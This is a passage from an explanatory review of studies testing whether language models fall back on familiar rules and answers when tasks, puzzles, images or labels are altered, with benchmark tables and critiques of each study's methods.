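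The notation makes the score even harder to interpret. In one of the variant's openings, a knight leaves the f-file, the column next to the king. No knight starts there in ordinary chess, so a model using the usual starting position might reject the move for that reason and still give the correct answer, "no".

GPT-4 showed clearer signs of reverting when it had to give coordinates for three objects in a room, each described by compass direction. In one variant, all the directions were rotated 180 degrees. GPT-4 stated the new coordinates of north, south, east and west correctly in every answer, but it placed all three objects correctly in only 9 of 100 rooms. Random placement would have succeeded in about 17. The below-chance score suggests that the model was using the usual directions, although the sample is small.

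### Are the variants simply harder?

GPT-4 may have done worse on the variants because they are harder or because it had less training on them. People also slow down on unfamiliar tasks. Some of the results help to test these explanations.

One room variant swaps north with south and another swaps east with west, so the two should be equally hard. GPT-4 scored 71% on the first and 23% on the second. Wu and colleagues suggest that the first was more familiar, since the vertical axis points up in some graphics programs and down in others, while the direction of the horizontal axis doesn't vary in this way.

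The results for number bases are similar. GPT-4 did much better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in base 9, even though base 9 is closer to base 10 and base 16 needs six extra digits.

These comparisons suggest that the variants are not harder in themselves. If anything, they support the idea that the model had practised the variants less. Counting default answers such as 89 would help distinguish lack of practice from reversion, but Wu and colleagues report only accuracy.

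Worked examples show how much of the gap came from lack of ability. In base 8, one example raised GPT-4's accuracy from 60.2% to 97.3%, and sixteen raised it to the base-10 level, so GPT-4 could evidently already add in base 8. In base 9, sixteen examples raised accuracy from 38.6% to 88.4%, with most of the improvement coming from the first eight. Part of the base-9 gap therefore came from failing to use a skill the model had, and the rest may reflect weaker skill.

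The comprehension checks do not resolve this objection, because counting in base 9 is much easier than adding in it. GPT-4 also got one in ten counting questions wrong, and a model that miscounts will make mistakes when adding too.

The logic task comes closest to holding difficulty constant. One of the researchers rewrote the premises of 81 problems to contradict common sense, for example replacing "dogs" with "headphones" in a statement about cute animals. The steps of the deduction stayed the same, and the prompt included an instruction to ignore real-world knowledge. GPT-4's accuracy still fell from 98.8% to 82.7%. Part of that fall may come from how the problems were selected. The researchers chose ones where GPT-4's answers about the real world already matched the correct answer, which would have raised its score on the original versions.

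Wu and colleagues also analysed all 1,204 problems in their unaltered form. The models were more often right when the correct answer matched their own judgement of the conclusion, and when more of the premises were true. This pattern would be expected if the models were partly answering from general knowledge, though some problems could be harder for other reasons.

None of these results shows how people would do. Wu and colleagues did not test people, but suggest that they might do worse on the variants under time pressure and could manage them with time to think and revise. This is plausible for arithmetic in base 9 but less obviously true of guitar chords in a strange tuning. Human scores would help to separate the effect of unfamiliarity from a failing specific to language models, as they did in the test that asked models to count a rabbit's ears.

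Wu and colleagues conclude that models both reason and recite, to degrees that vary by task. Their evidence supports this, since GPT-4 usually scored above chance on the variants, and models that did well on the usual tasks tended to do well on the variants too.

### Fictional worlds and altered payoffs

Models from 2024 could usually follow a stated rule that contradicted everyday knowledge, at least when they chose from a list of answers. *KOR-Bench* (Ma, Du and colleagues, 2024) contains 250 multiple-choice questions about 25 fictional worlds from films, television, anime and games. Each prompt described the world's rules, usually at length, and the right answer differed from the real-life one. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, answered 92.8% correctly, and GPT-4o answered 92.0% correctly.

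Ma and colleagues also report how often each model gave the real-life answer, which is the default here. The table shows their percentages as counts, along with the default-match share calculated from them.

| Model | Errors (of 250) | Real-life answers | Default-match share |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 18 | 13 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22 | 15 | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 405B Instruct | 31 | 23 | 74% |
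| Qwen2.5 0.5B Instruct | 158 | 35 | 22% |

If the questions had four options, a third of errors would be default answers by chance. The share was well above that for the four stronger models, so most of their few errors look like reversion. The smallest Qwen model gave more default answers in total than the others, but it also made far more errors of other kinds, so default answers were a low share of its errors. This suggests that it mostly failed for other reasons.

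The questions may have been easier than questions about newly invented worlds, because the settings come from published works. A model that read about a film in training may already have learned the fictional answer as well as the everyday one.

Ma and colleagues also tested puzzles with newly defined rules, on which o1-preview scored only 36.8%. These puzzles have no default answer from everyday knowledge, but they require many steps and often spatial reasoning. Whether a rule contradicts a default therefore doesn't determine how hard it is to follow.

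In a small test, *Large Language Models Playing Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibrium Games* (Silva, 2024) changed the payoffs of rock-paper-scissors so that paper's win over rock was worth 2 dollars and the other wins stayed at 1 dollar. In the usual game, a player who chooses each move at random with equal probability cannot be exploited.

Suppose a player now chooses rock, paper and scissors with probabilities *r*, *p* and *s*. The opponent's average winnings per round are

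- *s* − 2*p* from playing rock
- 2*r* − *s* from playing paper
- *p* − *r* from playing scissors.

All three equal zero only when *s* is twice *p* and *p* equals *r*. The safe mixture is therefore 1/4 rock, 1/4 paper and 1/2 scissors. A player who plays each move a third of the time loses an average of a third of a dollar per round to an opponent who always plays paper.

Silva asked Mistral v0.3, an open model, to make its choice by writing Python code. The model's program chose among the three moves with equal probability, which is right only for the usual game. It also gave the payment for every win as 1 dollar. This second error is stronger evidence of reversion because the prompt stated the 2-dollar payment, whereas finding the new probabilities takes some algebra that the model was not explicitly asked to do. Silva reports a single response to the altered game, so the result shows that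 the error can happen but not how often.

### Unfamiliar rules, with and without an explanation

A model can fail to apply a changed rule because it has not worked out the rule, because it cannot carry it out, or because a familiar rule interferes. In *WITNESS*, Ning, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied the first two difficulties using puzzles whose rules are new to the player but do not contradict familiar ones. The player draws a path across a grid from a start to a goal, and has to discover the hidden rules for valid paths by trying paths and seeing which ones the game rejects.

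Current models do poorly at this. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did best of the 18 models tested on 17 private games, solving 24% of the levels. GPT-6 Astra solved 23%.

To test whether models struggled because they had to discover the rules, Ning and colleagues added a rule card to the prompt for each of eight other games, stating the rules in plain language. A control prompt of the same length explained the game's controls, as the card did, and gave general advice about testing hypotheses, but left out the rules. Scores run from 0 to 100 and compare the number of actions a model used with the number people needed; an unsolved level scores 0. Each model played the first five levels of every game five times, without extended reasoning.

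| Model | No extra text | General advice | True rules stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.9 | 63.6 | 97.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 8.0 | 9.1 | 10.1 |

Opus 5 solved all five levels in all 40 runs when the rules were stated, compared with 34 runs when it was given general advice. Its remaining difficulty with general advice was therefore nearly all in finding the rules. Qwen3.8-27B solved all five levels in 6 of its 40 runs whether it was given the rules or the advice, so it had trouble applying the rules even when they were stated.

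Qwen failed to apply the rules in the prompt even though these puzzles have no usual rule for a model to fall back on. Trouble applying stated rules may also explain a weak model's low accuracy in the earlier experiments, such as those with base-9 addition or swapped chess pieces. To show that a familiar rule interfered, an experiment must either count default answers or include an equally hard task without a familiar rule.

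### Altered scientific laws

Scientific laws can be used to test models on cases where the familiar rule is wrong and the model has evidence against it. *SCIGAME* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) alters each of 20 classical laws, for example by changing an exponent or adding an interaction between two quantities. A changed exponent might make gravity weaken with the cube of distance instead of the square. The altered laws keep the units consistent, so a model cannot reject them for mismatched units.

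A simulator produces measurements from one version of the law, and the model has to submit a formula that predicts new measurements. In the discovery setting, the model gets no candidate formulas. In the identification setting, the prompt supplies the original and altered formulas, combined into one expression with an unknown switch, *s*, which is 0 if the original law holds and 1 if the altered law holds.

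The table shows success rates for six of the nine models after they saw four measurements chosen in advance. Success required both accurate predictions and exactly the right formula. Each percentage covers 60 runs, three for each law.

| Model | Formulas supplied, original law | Formulas supplied, altered law | No formulas, original law | No formulas, altered law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 91.7 | 48.3 | 53.3 | 0.0 |
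| Qwen3.7 Plus | 81.7 | 38.3 | 48.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 90.0 | 40.0 | 55.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.3 | 85.0 | 60.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.3 | 96.7 | 65.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 81.7 | 88.3 | 66.7 | 0.0 |

Without candidate formulas, no model recovered any altered law exactly from four measurements. Zhao and colleagues suggest that familiar laws may keep models from accepting the altered ones. These failures are weak evidence for this, because four measurements may not be enough to determine an unfamiliar formula. A model can use the measurements to confirm an original law it recalls, but it has to infer an altered law from the data alone.

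GPT-6 Astra's errors also fit poorly with reversion. Its most common error, in 48% of failed runs, was failing to recover the exact equation. Zhao and colleagues note that powerful models tend to fit polynomials to the data instead of looking for a physical relation. A fitted polynomial may predict fairly well, but it is not the familiar law that a reverting model would give.

A second collection, of 24 relations from papers published between April and September 2026, helps test how much familiarity matters. The models had probably not seen these relations in training, because the papers appeared after the models' reported training cutoffs. Given four measurements and no candidate formulas, Astra recovered 20.8% of the original relations and 9.7% of the altered ones. Memory of the originals is unlikely to explain this gap, so the alterations may make some formulas harder to find. The gap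 was much larger for the classical laws, as expected if familiarity also matters. But Zhao and colleagues altered the two collections in different ways, so the gaps are not directly comparable.

Models also changed their predictions when they had more evidence. On the altered relations from recent papers, GPT-5.6 Sol's mean prediction score, where 1 is perfect, was 0.09 without measurements, 0.48 with four, and 0.79 when it could choose its own experiments and decide when to stop. A model that ignored the data in favor of its expectations would not improve like this. But when GPT-5.6 Terra could choose its own experiments, its rate of exact success on the same relations fell from 8.3% to 1.4%.

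The results with supplied formulas are better evidence about interference from a familiar law, because the model doesn't have to invent the altered formula and can use the measurements to work out which version holds. With the correct formula in the prompt, Sol and Astra did about as well on altered laws as on original ones, so contradicting a familiar law added little difficulty. For these models, as for Opus 5 with its rule card, most of the difficulty was in finding the rule.

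Weaker models did much worse on the altered laws even when given the formulas. GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate fell from 90% to 40%, and DeepSeek V4 Flash's from 91.7% to 48.3%. Both models usually submitted a correct formula when the familiar law held, so a general inability to do the task doesn't explain their failures on the altered laws. In some cases, the models may have made mistakes copying or simplifying a more complicated expression. In others, they may have chosen the familiar law even though the measurements contradicted it.

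That choice would resemble reversion but would not count as reversion, because Luna is not told in the prompt that the altered law holds. A direct test would be to tell Luna that *s* is 1 and count how often it still submits the original formula.

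## Does longer reasoning help when one condition of a familiar problem is changed?

Longer reasoning gives a model a chance to detect a changed condition in a familiar problem. In tests from 2025, it usually helped or made no difference on short items such as those in the Inverse Scaling Prize. It helped much less on well-known puzzles with one changed condition, and some models did considerably worse with it.

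Each puzzle test pairs a puzzle that probably appears many times in training data with a counterfactual variant for which the stock solution is wrong. In one pair from *Recitation over Reasoning*, two cars start 300 km apart and drive towards each other at 60 and 70 km/h. The gap closes at 130 km/h, so they meet after about 2.3 hours. In the variant, the cars drive away from each other and never meet, so the default answer of 2.3 hours is wrong. The variant is no harder than the original because it needs no calculation.

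### How the infertile rabbits start to breed

The rabbit puzzle shows at which point a model can lose the condition. In the usual version, each pair of rabbits produces one new pair a month from its second month of life, and none die. The number of pairs in month *n* is

F(*n*) = F(*n* − 1) + F(*n* − 2).

The first term counts the pairs alive a month earlier, and the second counts the newborn pairs, one for each pair alive two months earlier. Starting from a single pair, this gives 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, up to 144 in the twelfth month. If the first pair is permanently infertile, there are no newborns, so the second term disappears and the answer is one pair in every month.

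In Jang and colleagues' example, a model without extended reasoning concluded that the population stays constant. The reasoning model also considered this literal reading, but dismissed it as "trivial" and applied the usual growth rule. Every later calculation can be correct, so checking the arithmetic would not reveal the error. The model would have to recheck the sentence where it replaced "permanently" with "temporarily".

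Jang and colleagues distinguish three ways in which models override a condition:

- In interpretation overload, the model tries several readings of a plain condition instead of accepting the obvious one. The rabbit case fits this description.
- In input distrust, the model assumes a typing or translation error, as it did when a puzzle's text denied being a Tower of Hanoi problem.
- In partial instruction attention, the model uses only some of the instructions, usually the later or more prominent ones.

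Some responses make the replacement explicit. In a classic puzzle included in *PHANTOM RECALL*, three ants start at the corners of a triangle, and each walks along an edge in a random direction. They avoid a collision only if all three go the same way, which happens in 2 of the 8 possible cases, so the chance of a collision is 3/4. In the variant, all the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", so none collide. One response explicitly reinterpreted this phrase as "randomly pick a direction" and answered 3/4. That reading is defensible because "randomly" has no purpose if every ant must go clockwise. The phrase "permanently infertile" is much less ambiguous.

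Jang and colleagues measured how much of a model's reasoning follows the stock solution by comparing each paragraph with reference solutions to the original and changed problems. Their contamination ratio is the share of paragraphs that more closely resemble the original problem's solution. Accuracy stayed fairly level until this ratio reached about 40%, and then fell steeply. When reasoning models got the answer wrong, the ratio tended to rise as the reasoning went on.

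That pattern would appear if models began with the stated condition and then drifted away from it. But the measure has a built-in bias, because the correct solution to a changed puzzle may be two lines long, and almost any lengthy reasoning will look more like the original puzzle's longer solution.

### Switching reasoning on and off

Running the same model with and without reasoning is the fairest way to test whether reasoning helps. Jang and colleagues did this on 80 altered versions of ten classic puzzles and on 84 altered mathematics problems. One puzzle states that 12 coins are identical and asks which is heavier. Another asks how to measure 3 gallons when one of the jugs holds exactly 3 gallons.

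The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the puzzles and on the 34 problems adapted from the AIME competition. In the first four rows, the experimenters switched reasoning on or off in a single model. The last two rows compare a model with a related model trained to reason.

| Model | Puzzles, no extended reasoning | Puzzles, extended reasoning | AIME, no extended reasoning | AIME, extended reasoning |
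|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.7 | 37.2 | 43.4 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 64.5 | 38.0 | 42.7 | 20.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.3 | 52.8 | 50.7 | 46.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.9 | 65.6 | 52.2 | 46.1 |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 54.0 | 50.6 | 45.6 | 39.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B | 30.2 | 38.4 | 45.8 | 42.5 |

The effect of reasoning depends heavily on the model. On the puzzles, reasoning lowered the scores of the two Qwen3 models by about 30 and 27 points and Claude's by 20. Gemini's score did not change, and QwQ scored higher than the related non-reasoning model. On the AIME problems, all six reasoning versions scored lower, but the margins of error are 5 to 8 points, and only the two Qwen3 models had a clear drop.

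Jang and colleagues emphasise a different score, which counts only attempts where the model registered the changed condition. On that score, reasoning versions did worse in nearly every pair, including QwQ on the puzzles. But Qwen2.5-32B registered the condition in 73% of its puzzle attempts and QwQ in 98%. If Qwen2.5 missed the condition mainly on the harder puzzles, its score is based on an easier set of puzzles than QwQ's. The percentages in the table avoid this problem because they count every attempt.

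The answer key is another weakness of the mathematics half. A language model wrote five altered versions of each source problem, and a second model and a person then removed the unsuitable ones, but some faulty problems remained. One sample asks for all real *x* that satisfy (*x*² + 2*x* + 1) ÷ (*x*² − 1) = 2, and its key lists 3 and −1. But −1 makes the denominator zero, so the only solution is 3. Another asks for the least possible *a* + *b* when *b* can be any number above 1, so there is no least value. A careful solver loses marks on such problems. The puzzles are therefore better evidence, because their answers are obvious once one reads the condition.

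*Recitation over Reasoning* presents a larger test, RoR-Bench, with 158 pairs of text problems and 57 pairs of image problems in Chinese. Seventeen people collected simple puzzles from the internet, many of them meant for children, and changed as few words as possible to make each one need a different solution. On the text problems, scores fell by an average of 52 percentage points from the original to the changed versions. Five of the 25 model configurations lost more than 60 points, including DeepSeek-R1, which fell from 86.5% to 22.7%.

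The researchers chose original puzzles that leading models could already solve, so the gap is probably somewhat larger than it would be on puzzles chosen at random. They also included 32 text problems without a solution, and many models, including DeepSeek-R1, recognised fewer than 10% of these as unsolvable. Such failures could occur because models assume that every problem has an answer. But the 32 problems are only a fifth of the text set, so failing all of them would lower a model's score by 20 points, much less than the average drop.

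RoR-Bench includes scores for two models with and without reasoning. With reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 77.3% to 80.0% on the original problems but fell from 26.8% to 25.1% on the changed ones. Gemini 2.0 Flash's score rose from 73.7% to 81.9% on the originals but only from 21.4% to 23.8% on the changed problems. Reasoning widened the gap between original and changed problems for both models, mainly because it improved their scores on the originals. Claude's drop of under 2 points on the changed problems is much smaller than its 20-point drop on the puzzles of Jang and colleagues, perhaps because it already failed nearly three quarters of the changed RoR-Bench problems without reasoning.

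OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, nevertheless scored highest on the changed text problems, at 29.9%. Telling o1 that the problem was correct raised this score to 41.0% and left its score on the original problems at 86%. Mistral-Large-2 had gained less from the assurance.

Results from *PHANTOM RECALL* look more favourable to reasoning. The paper tested eleven models on 25 classic puzzles and 149 new variants of them. The strongest models solved nearly all the originals, but none of the six commercial models solved more than 60% of the variants. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, solved 59.7%, and GPT-4o, which does not use extended reasoning, solved 29.5%. o3 solved 48 variants that GPT-4o missed, and missed 3 that GPT-4o solved.

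Reasoning may account for some of that lead, but o3 is also a newer model with different training. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat Gemini 2.5 Flash by 10 points and Claude Sonnet 4 beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 8, but these comparisons are also between different models. Switching reasoning on in a single model is a better test, and in most cases that helped little or not at all.

### Longer and shorter reasoning in the same model

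If reasoning gives a model time to drift from the stated condition, cutting it short should help. Jang and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-32B by stopping its reasoning after a set number of tokens and making it answer immediately. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the altered AIME problems and the originals.

| Limit on reasoning | Altered problems | Original problems |
|---|---|---|
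| 2,000 tokens | 51.5 | 28.7 |
| 6,000 tokens | 39.7 | 50.0 |
| 10,000 tokens | 36.0 | 57.4 |
| No limit | 29.6 | 72.8 |

The two columns move in opposite directions. With a limit of 2,000 tokens, Qwen3-32B did better on the altered problems than on the originals. Many of the altered problems need very little work. In one example, the experimenters changed a question about winning exactly five of six races to one about winning exactly one of one race, given that the runner had won it. A short limit suits such a problem, but users don't know in advance which problems are like this, and the same limit lowered the score on the originals by 44 points.

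Qwen3-32B also scored higher with 2,000 tokens (51.5%) than with no extended reasoning (43.4%). A little reasoning may therefore work better than none or a lot, although the margins of error overlap.

OpenAI's o4-mini, which lets users choose a level of reasoning effort, did not show the same decline. On the altered problems from MATH500, a collection of competition-style mathematics questions, it scored 26.5% at low effort, 37.5% at medium and 38.5% at high. On the altered AIME problems it scored 19.1%, 25.0% and 22.8%. Jang and colleagues describe this as consistent improvement, which is true of MATH500, but the AIME score fell between medium and high effort. Their main comparison between reasoning and non-reasoning models uses o4-mini's low-effort mathematics scores, so it understates how well the model can do.

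Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, studied reasoning length more systematically with nine reasoning models. Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering, and it increases with longer reasoning. In one set-up, the prompt gave the model a reasoning budget. In the other, the model chose how long to reason, and the researchers sampled five answers to each question and compared those with shorter and longer reasoning.

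Some very simple questions included distractions. A prompt might say that you have an apple and an orange, add irrelevant probabilities or computer code, and ask how many fruits you have. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but with irrelevant probabilities its accuracy fell to 85–90% as its reasoning grew longer. This is a failure of long reasoning but not reversion, because the question has no usual answer that differs from 2.

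A variant that uses famous paradoxes is closer to reversion. One question says that in a room of *n* people there is a 50.7% chance that at least two share a birthday, and asks how many rooms there are. The answer is 1. The models often likened the question to the birthday paradox and began to work through the paradox's solution. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek R1 became less accurate with larger reasoning budgets.

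Gema and colleagues then added irrelevant mathematical puzzles to these questions. Accuracy tended to rise, most clearly for o3, even though extra distractions should make a question harder. They attribute the rise to the paradox becoming harder to recognise, so that the model answered the question it was actually asked. The errors in this test fall outside the strict definition of reversion because the prompts do not set an unusual rule, but they support the idea that recognising a familiar problem can prompt a model to apply its usual solution where that solution does not fit.

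Results need more caution when models choose the length of their own answers. With five distractions in the fruit question, DeepSeek R1 was right in about 70% of its shortest answers and 30% of its longest. A model may write more because it is already making an error, so the extra length could result from the error instead of causing it. Longer reasoning also does not always accompany lower accuracy. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Qwen 2.5 averaged 51 reasoning steps when it answered wrongly, compared with 5 for Llama 3.1, yet Qwen was more accurate. Comparisons between assigned reasoning budgets are better evidence about cause, although models followed their budgets only loosely.

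Longer reasoning can also lead a model to abandon a sound assumption. Gema and colleagues asked models to predict students' grades from data about their habits. Without extended reasoning, Claude Opus 4 relied mostly on study hours, the obvious guess and the best predictor in the data. With larger reasoning budgets, it gave more weight to sleep and stress, and its predictions got worse. Including solved examples in the prompt largely prevented this.

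A prompt can also change how a model reasons without specifying how long the reasoning should be. The structured prompt in *PHANTOM RECALL* tells the model to read the problem twice, list the given information, solve it step by step and check the answer against the question. It also forbids memorised solutions and any "standard" interpretation that the problem does not state. Accuracy on the variants rose for all five open models. The smallest gain was 4.7 points for Llama 3.1 (from 30.9% to 35.6%), and the largest was 10.1 points for InternLM (from 26.8% to 36.9%).

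Even with this prompt, the best of the five, Qwen 2.5, solved only 56.4% of the variants. The researchers repeatedly refined the wording after watching models fail on benchmark problems, so the gains may be smaller on new puzzles. The prompt also combines many instructions, so the overall gain does not show which of them helped.

### The Inverse Scaling Prize tasks with more reasoning

Gema and colleagues also reran nine of the contest's eleven winning tasks with Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3. Longer reasoning mostly did no harm, although larger models had once done worse than smaller ones on these tasks. On Resisting Correction, where the model must copy a sentence without correcting its errors, all three models improved as they reasoned for longer. On Redefine, Sonnet 4 improved and the two OpenAI models stayed about level. Sonnet 4 also improved on Pattern Match Suppression, and none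 of the three changed much on NeQA.

On Memo Trap, which asks for a new ending to a well-known phrase, the two OpenAI models improved with more reasoning. Sonnet 4 did worse once it used extended reasoning, and stayed at that lower level however long it reasoned. On several of the other tasks, scores were already close to 100%, which left little room for improvement.

These results are compatible with the losses on changed puzzles, partly because the tasks differ. In Redefine, the prompt states the new value of π and the answer follows in one step, so a model that writes down the new value has almost finished. A changed puzzle resembles a problem whose known solution takes many steps, which gives the model more opportunities to return to that solution as it works. This explanation is plausible, but none of the experiments varied the number of steps while holding everything else constant.

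The choice of models also matters. The Prize retest did not include the Qwen3 models, which had the largest losses on changed puzzles. It did include o4-mini, and the two studies broadly agree on that model because it also improved with more effort on the altered MATH500 problems.

All of these text-puzzle scores come from models released by mid-2025, and 2026 models may score differently on the same puzzles. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on Redefine is a reason to expect some improvement, but it is only weak evidence about puzzles with familiar solutions, because more reasoning did no harm on Redefine even for the 2025 models.

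### Five-legged animals

Another way to test whether reasoning helps is to show models pictures that contradict what they know about the subject. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, the researchers used an image generator to add a leg to 91 animals (23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals) and asked five models from 2025 to count the legs. Mean accuracy was 2.1%, and a typical answer for a five-legged mammal was four. The same models made no mistakes on a set of unaltered pictures.

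The full test covers seven kinds of image, including altered logos, flags and chessboards. Mean accuracy was 17%, and 75.7% of all answers were the default. The test also includes some unaltered optical illusions, for which the default is correct, so these two figures do not give the exact share of errors that were default answers. People working under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96%, which suggests that some of the images were hard to judge even without a strong expectation.

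Reasoning made little difference overall. The three reasoning models scored between 16.0% and 20.3%, and the two models without extended reasoning scored 13.9% and 16.6%. The exception was counting chess pieces on a board with one piece missing or replaced, where the reasoning models scored 27% to 44% and the others about 9%. On the animal questions, GPT-4.1, which does not use extended reasoning, scored highest at 9.5%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model, got none right.

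On a subset of the questions, accuracy rose to about 40% as the number of reasoning tokens increased, then declined. The share of default answers kept falling throughout, so other mistakes must have become more common after the peak. Because the researchers did not assign the length of the reasoning, the longest reasoning may also have come from the hardest images. OpenAI's o3 used no reasoning tokens on 36% of the questions.

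The 2026 follow-up by Alzahrani and colleagues, *CounterCount*, used 554 pairs of pictures, mostly with few parts to count, so that counting would be easy. It tested 16 models, including Anthropic's Sonnet 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and the open model Qwen3.8-27B. They averaged 49.5% accuracy on edited pictures, much higher than the 17% in the earlier test, but the pictures and question formats also differ, so the increase does not measure progress. Most errors were still the usual count, so the problem persists in newer models.

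Models gave the usual number in 64% to 67% of cases when the edit removed a part, such as one of an animal's four legs, but in only 22% to 36% when it added parts. Larger models did better within most of the open families, but in Gemma-3 they gave the default answer more often than smaller ones.

Alzahrani and colleagues switched off reasoning for their main results and tested it separately on four open models, two Qwen3.5 and two Gemma-4. Reasoning raised accuracy on the edited pictures by an average of 3.8 points and lowered the share of default answers by 3.2 points. Across all 16 models, a sentence warning that some images were altered and asking the model to count only what it saw raised accuracy by a similar amount, 4.3 points, to 53.8%. They tested Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna only with reasoning off.

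## Can models give the opposite of the usual answer when told to?

An instruction can also reverse the goal of a familiar task, such as when a model is told to answer a quiz question incorrectly. If the model knows that Tokyo is the capital of Japan, it can simply name another city, without working out a new rule. A model acting as a judge faces a similar reversal when it is told to reward what it would usually penalise.

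When told to give a wrong answer, language models from 2022 mostly gave the correct one anyway. By 2026, a model with 27 billion parameters could answer wrongly on request for nearly all the multiple-choice questions it knew the answers to, while models with 2 billion parameters or fewer still usually failed.

### Asking for incorrect answers in 2022

In *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Prompts?*, Jang, Ye and Seo (2022) tested models on nine datasets, three each for commonsense reasoning, sentence completion and question answering. They wrote an original prompt and a negated prompt for each dataset. In one pair, the original prompt asks the model to generate "the correct answer" and the negated prompt asks for "the incorrect answer". The models answered 300 items from each dataset under both prompts by choosing between supplied options, and any wrong option counted as right under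 the negated prompt.

Larger models in the GPT-3 and OPT families did better on the original prompts and worse on the negated ones. The two scores averaged about 50% at every model size, as they would if the models ignored the word "incorrect". For example, a model that picks the correct option for 80% of items under both prompts scores 80% on the original prompts and 20% on the negated ones, for an average of 50%. Guessing would also average 50%, but the two scores would not move apart as models grew. The larger models were evidently treating opposite instructions as the same, much as models in NeQA overlooked the word "not".

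Training models to follow instructions did not solve the problem. The larger versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT and of T0, a pair of models trained on many tasks phrased as instructions, again did worse on the negated prompts than the smaller ones. Adding solved examples brought the average clearly above 50% only for GPT-3 on question answering.

Jang, Ye and Seo also trained small OPT models on negated prompts. The models' scores rose on negated prompts but fell on the original ones, so the average remained near 50%. However, the training data contained only negated prompts, so a model could do well in training by always giving a wrong answer, whether or not the prompt asked for one. Training on a mixture of both kinds of prompt would have been a better test of whether the models could learn the difference.

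For comparison, three 13-year-olds answered 50 original and 50 negated items from each of three datasets. The best method for models scored 31.3 percentage points lower than the children, averaged across original and negated prompts. Three children are a small sample, but the gap is large enough to show that the negated prompts were not especially hard to understand.

Jang, Ye and Seo suggest that the models fail because ordinary requests far outnumber negated ones in pretraining text, though they did not test this. GPT-3 and OPT may fail for a simpler reason. They had only learned to continue text, and a wrong answer is an unlikely continuation of a question, even after an instruction to give one.

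### Reversing the labels in the examples

Flipped labels call for the opposite answer without using a word such as "incorrect". Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, used them in the following way:

1. They took a task with two labels, such as deciding whether a film review is positive or negative.
2. They put 16 examples of each kind in the prompt and swapped the labels on some or all of them.
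3. They asked the model to label a new review.
4. They scored its answer against the review's true label, which they did not swap.

The scorer uses the original labels, so when all the labels in the examples are flipped, a model that follows them scores below chance. It calls a positive review negative, which counts as wrong. If it normally labels 80% of reviews correctly and reverses every answer, it scores 20%. A model that ignores the flip keeps its usual accuracy, and one that guesses scores 50%. When half of the labels are flipped, the examples are random and there is no rule to follow.

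OpenAI's text-davinci-002 averaged 90.3% accuracy over six tasks with ordinary labels and 22.5% with all labels flipped. Reversing every answer would have given 9.7%, so the model followed the flipped labels most of the time. The accuracy of Google's PaLM fell as low as 31%. Smaller models changed their answers much less, and no GPT-3 model, even the one with 175 billion parameters, fell clearly below 50%.

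Jerry Wei and colleagues conclude that the ability to override a prior emerges as models grow. On Redefine, by contrast, larger models of the same period did worse. One likely reason for the difference is that 32 consistent examples make the intended rule much clearer than a single line redefining π. Adding one solved item also stopped the decline on Redefine.

Instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks phrased as instructions, made the models less likely to give flipped answers. Google made Flan-PaLM by training PaLM this way, and no size of Flan-PaLM fell below 50% accuracy against the original labels, even when all the labels in the examples were flipped. But when Jerry Wei and colleagues replaced "positive" and "negative" with the meaningless labels "foo" and "bar", Flan-PaLM did better than PaLM, by 9.6 points at 8 billion parameters. The training seems to have improved the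 models' ability to learn from examples, but increased their reliance on the labels' ordinary meanings even more.

Training models to follow instructions does not always have the same effect. OpenAI had also trained text-davinci-002 this way, and it flipped its answers more than any other model whose score is given above. Jerry Wei and colleagues could not tell whether it differed from GPT-3 in other ways, so they did not compare the two to isolate the effect of the training.

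### An override rate that can only be zero

In November 2025, Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, reported that small open models cannot learn reversed labels at all. He tested eight models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on eight tasks, with up to eight examples in the prompt. His main measure, the "semantic override rate", was exactly zero for every model on every task. It is defined as

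override rate = answers equal to both the true label and the flipped label ÷ all usable answers.

The true label of a positive review is "positive" and the flipped label is "negative". No answer can match both, so the rate is zero for any model, including one that follows the flipped examples perfectly. The zeros therefore give no information about what the models learned.

The accuracy scores in the same paper indicate how often the models gave the flipped label, because in a task with two labels, every usable answer that does not match the true label matches the flipped one. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of two versions of Llama 3.1 8B after eight examples. The base version has only been pretrained, while the instruct version has also had instruction tuning. In the columns for flipped labels, a lower score means the model followed the examples more often.

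| Task | Base, ordinary labels | Base, flipped labels | Instruct, ordinary labels | Instruct, flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 91.9 | 37.4 | 92.5 | 47.4 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 92.2 | 41.1 | 93.7 | 48.4 |
| Hate speech (ETHOS) | 75.2 | 34.6 | 66.8 | 53.7 |
| Paraphrases (MRPC) | 71.1 | 54.4 | 64.6 | 44.7 |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 77.3 | 60.1 | 78.4 | 71.6 |

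The base model gave the flipped label for 62.6% of the SST-2 reviews and 65.4% of the ETHOS texts, so it had partly learned the reversed mapping. It might have learned it more fully with more examples. Its accuracy on SST-2, measured against the original labels, fell from 78.5% with one flipped example to 66.4% with four and 37.4% with eight, and Jerry Wei and colleagues had used 32.

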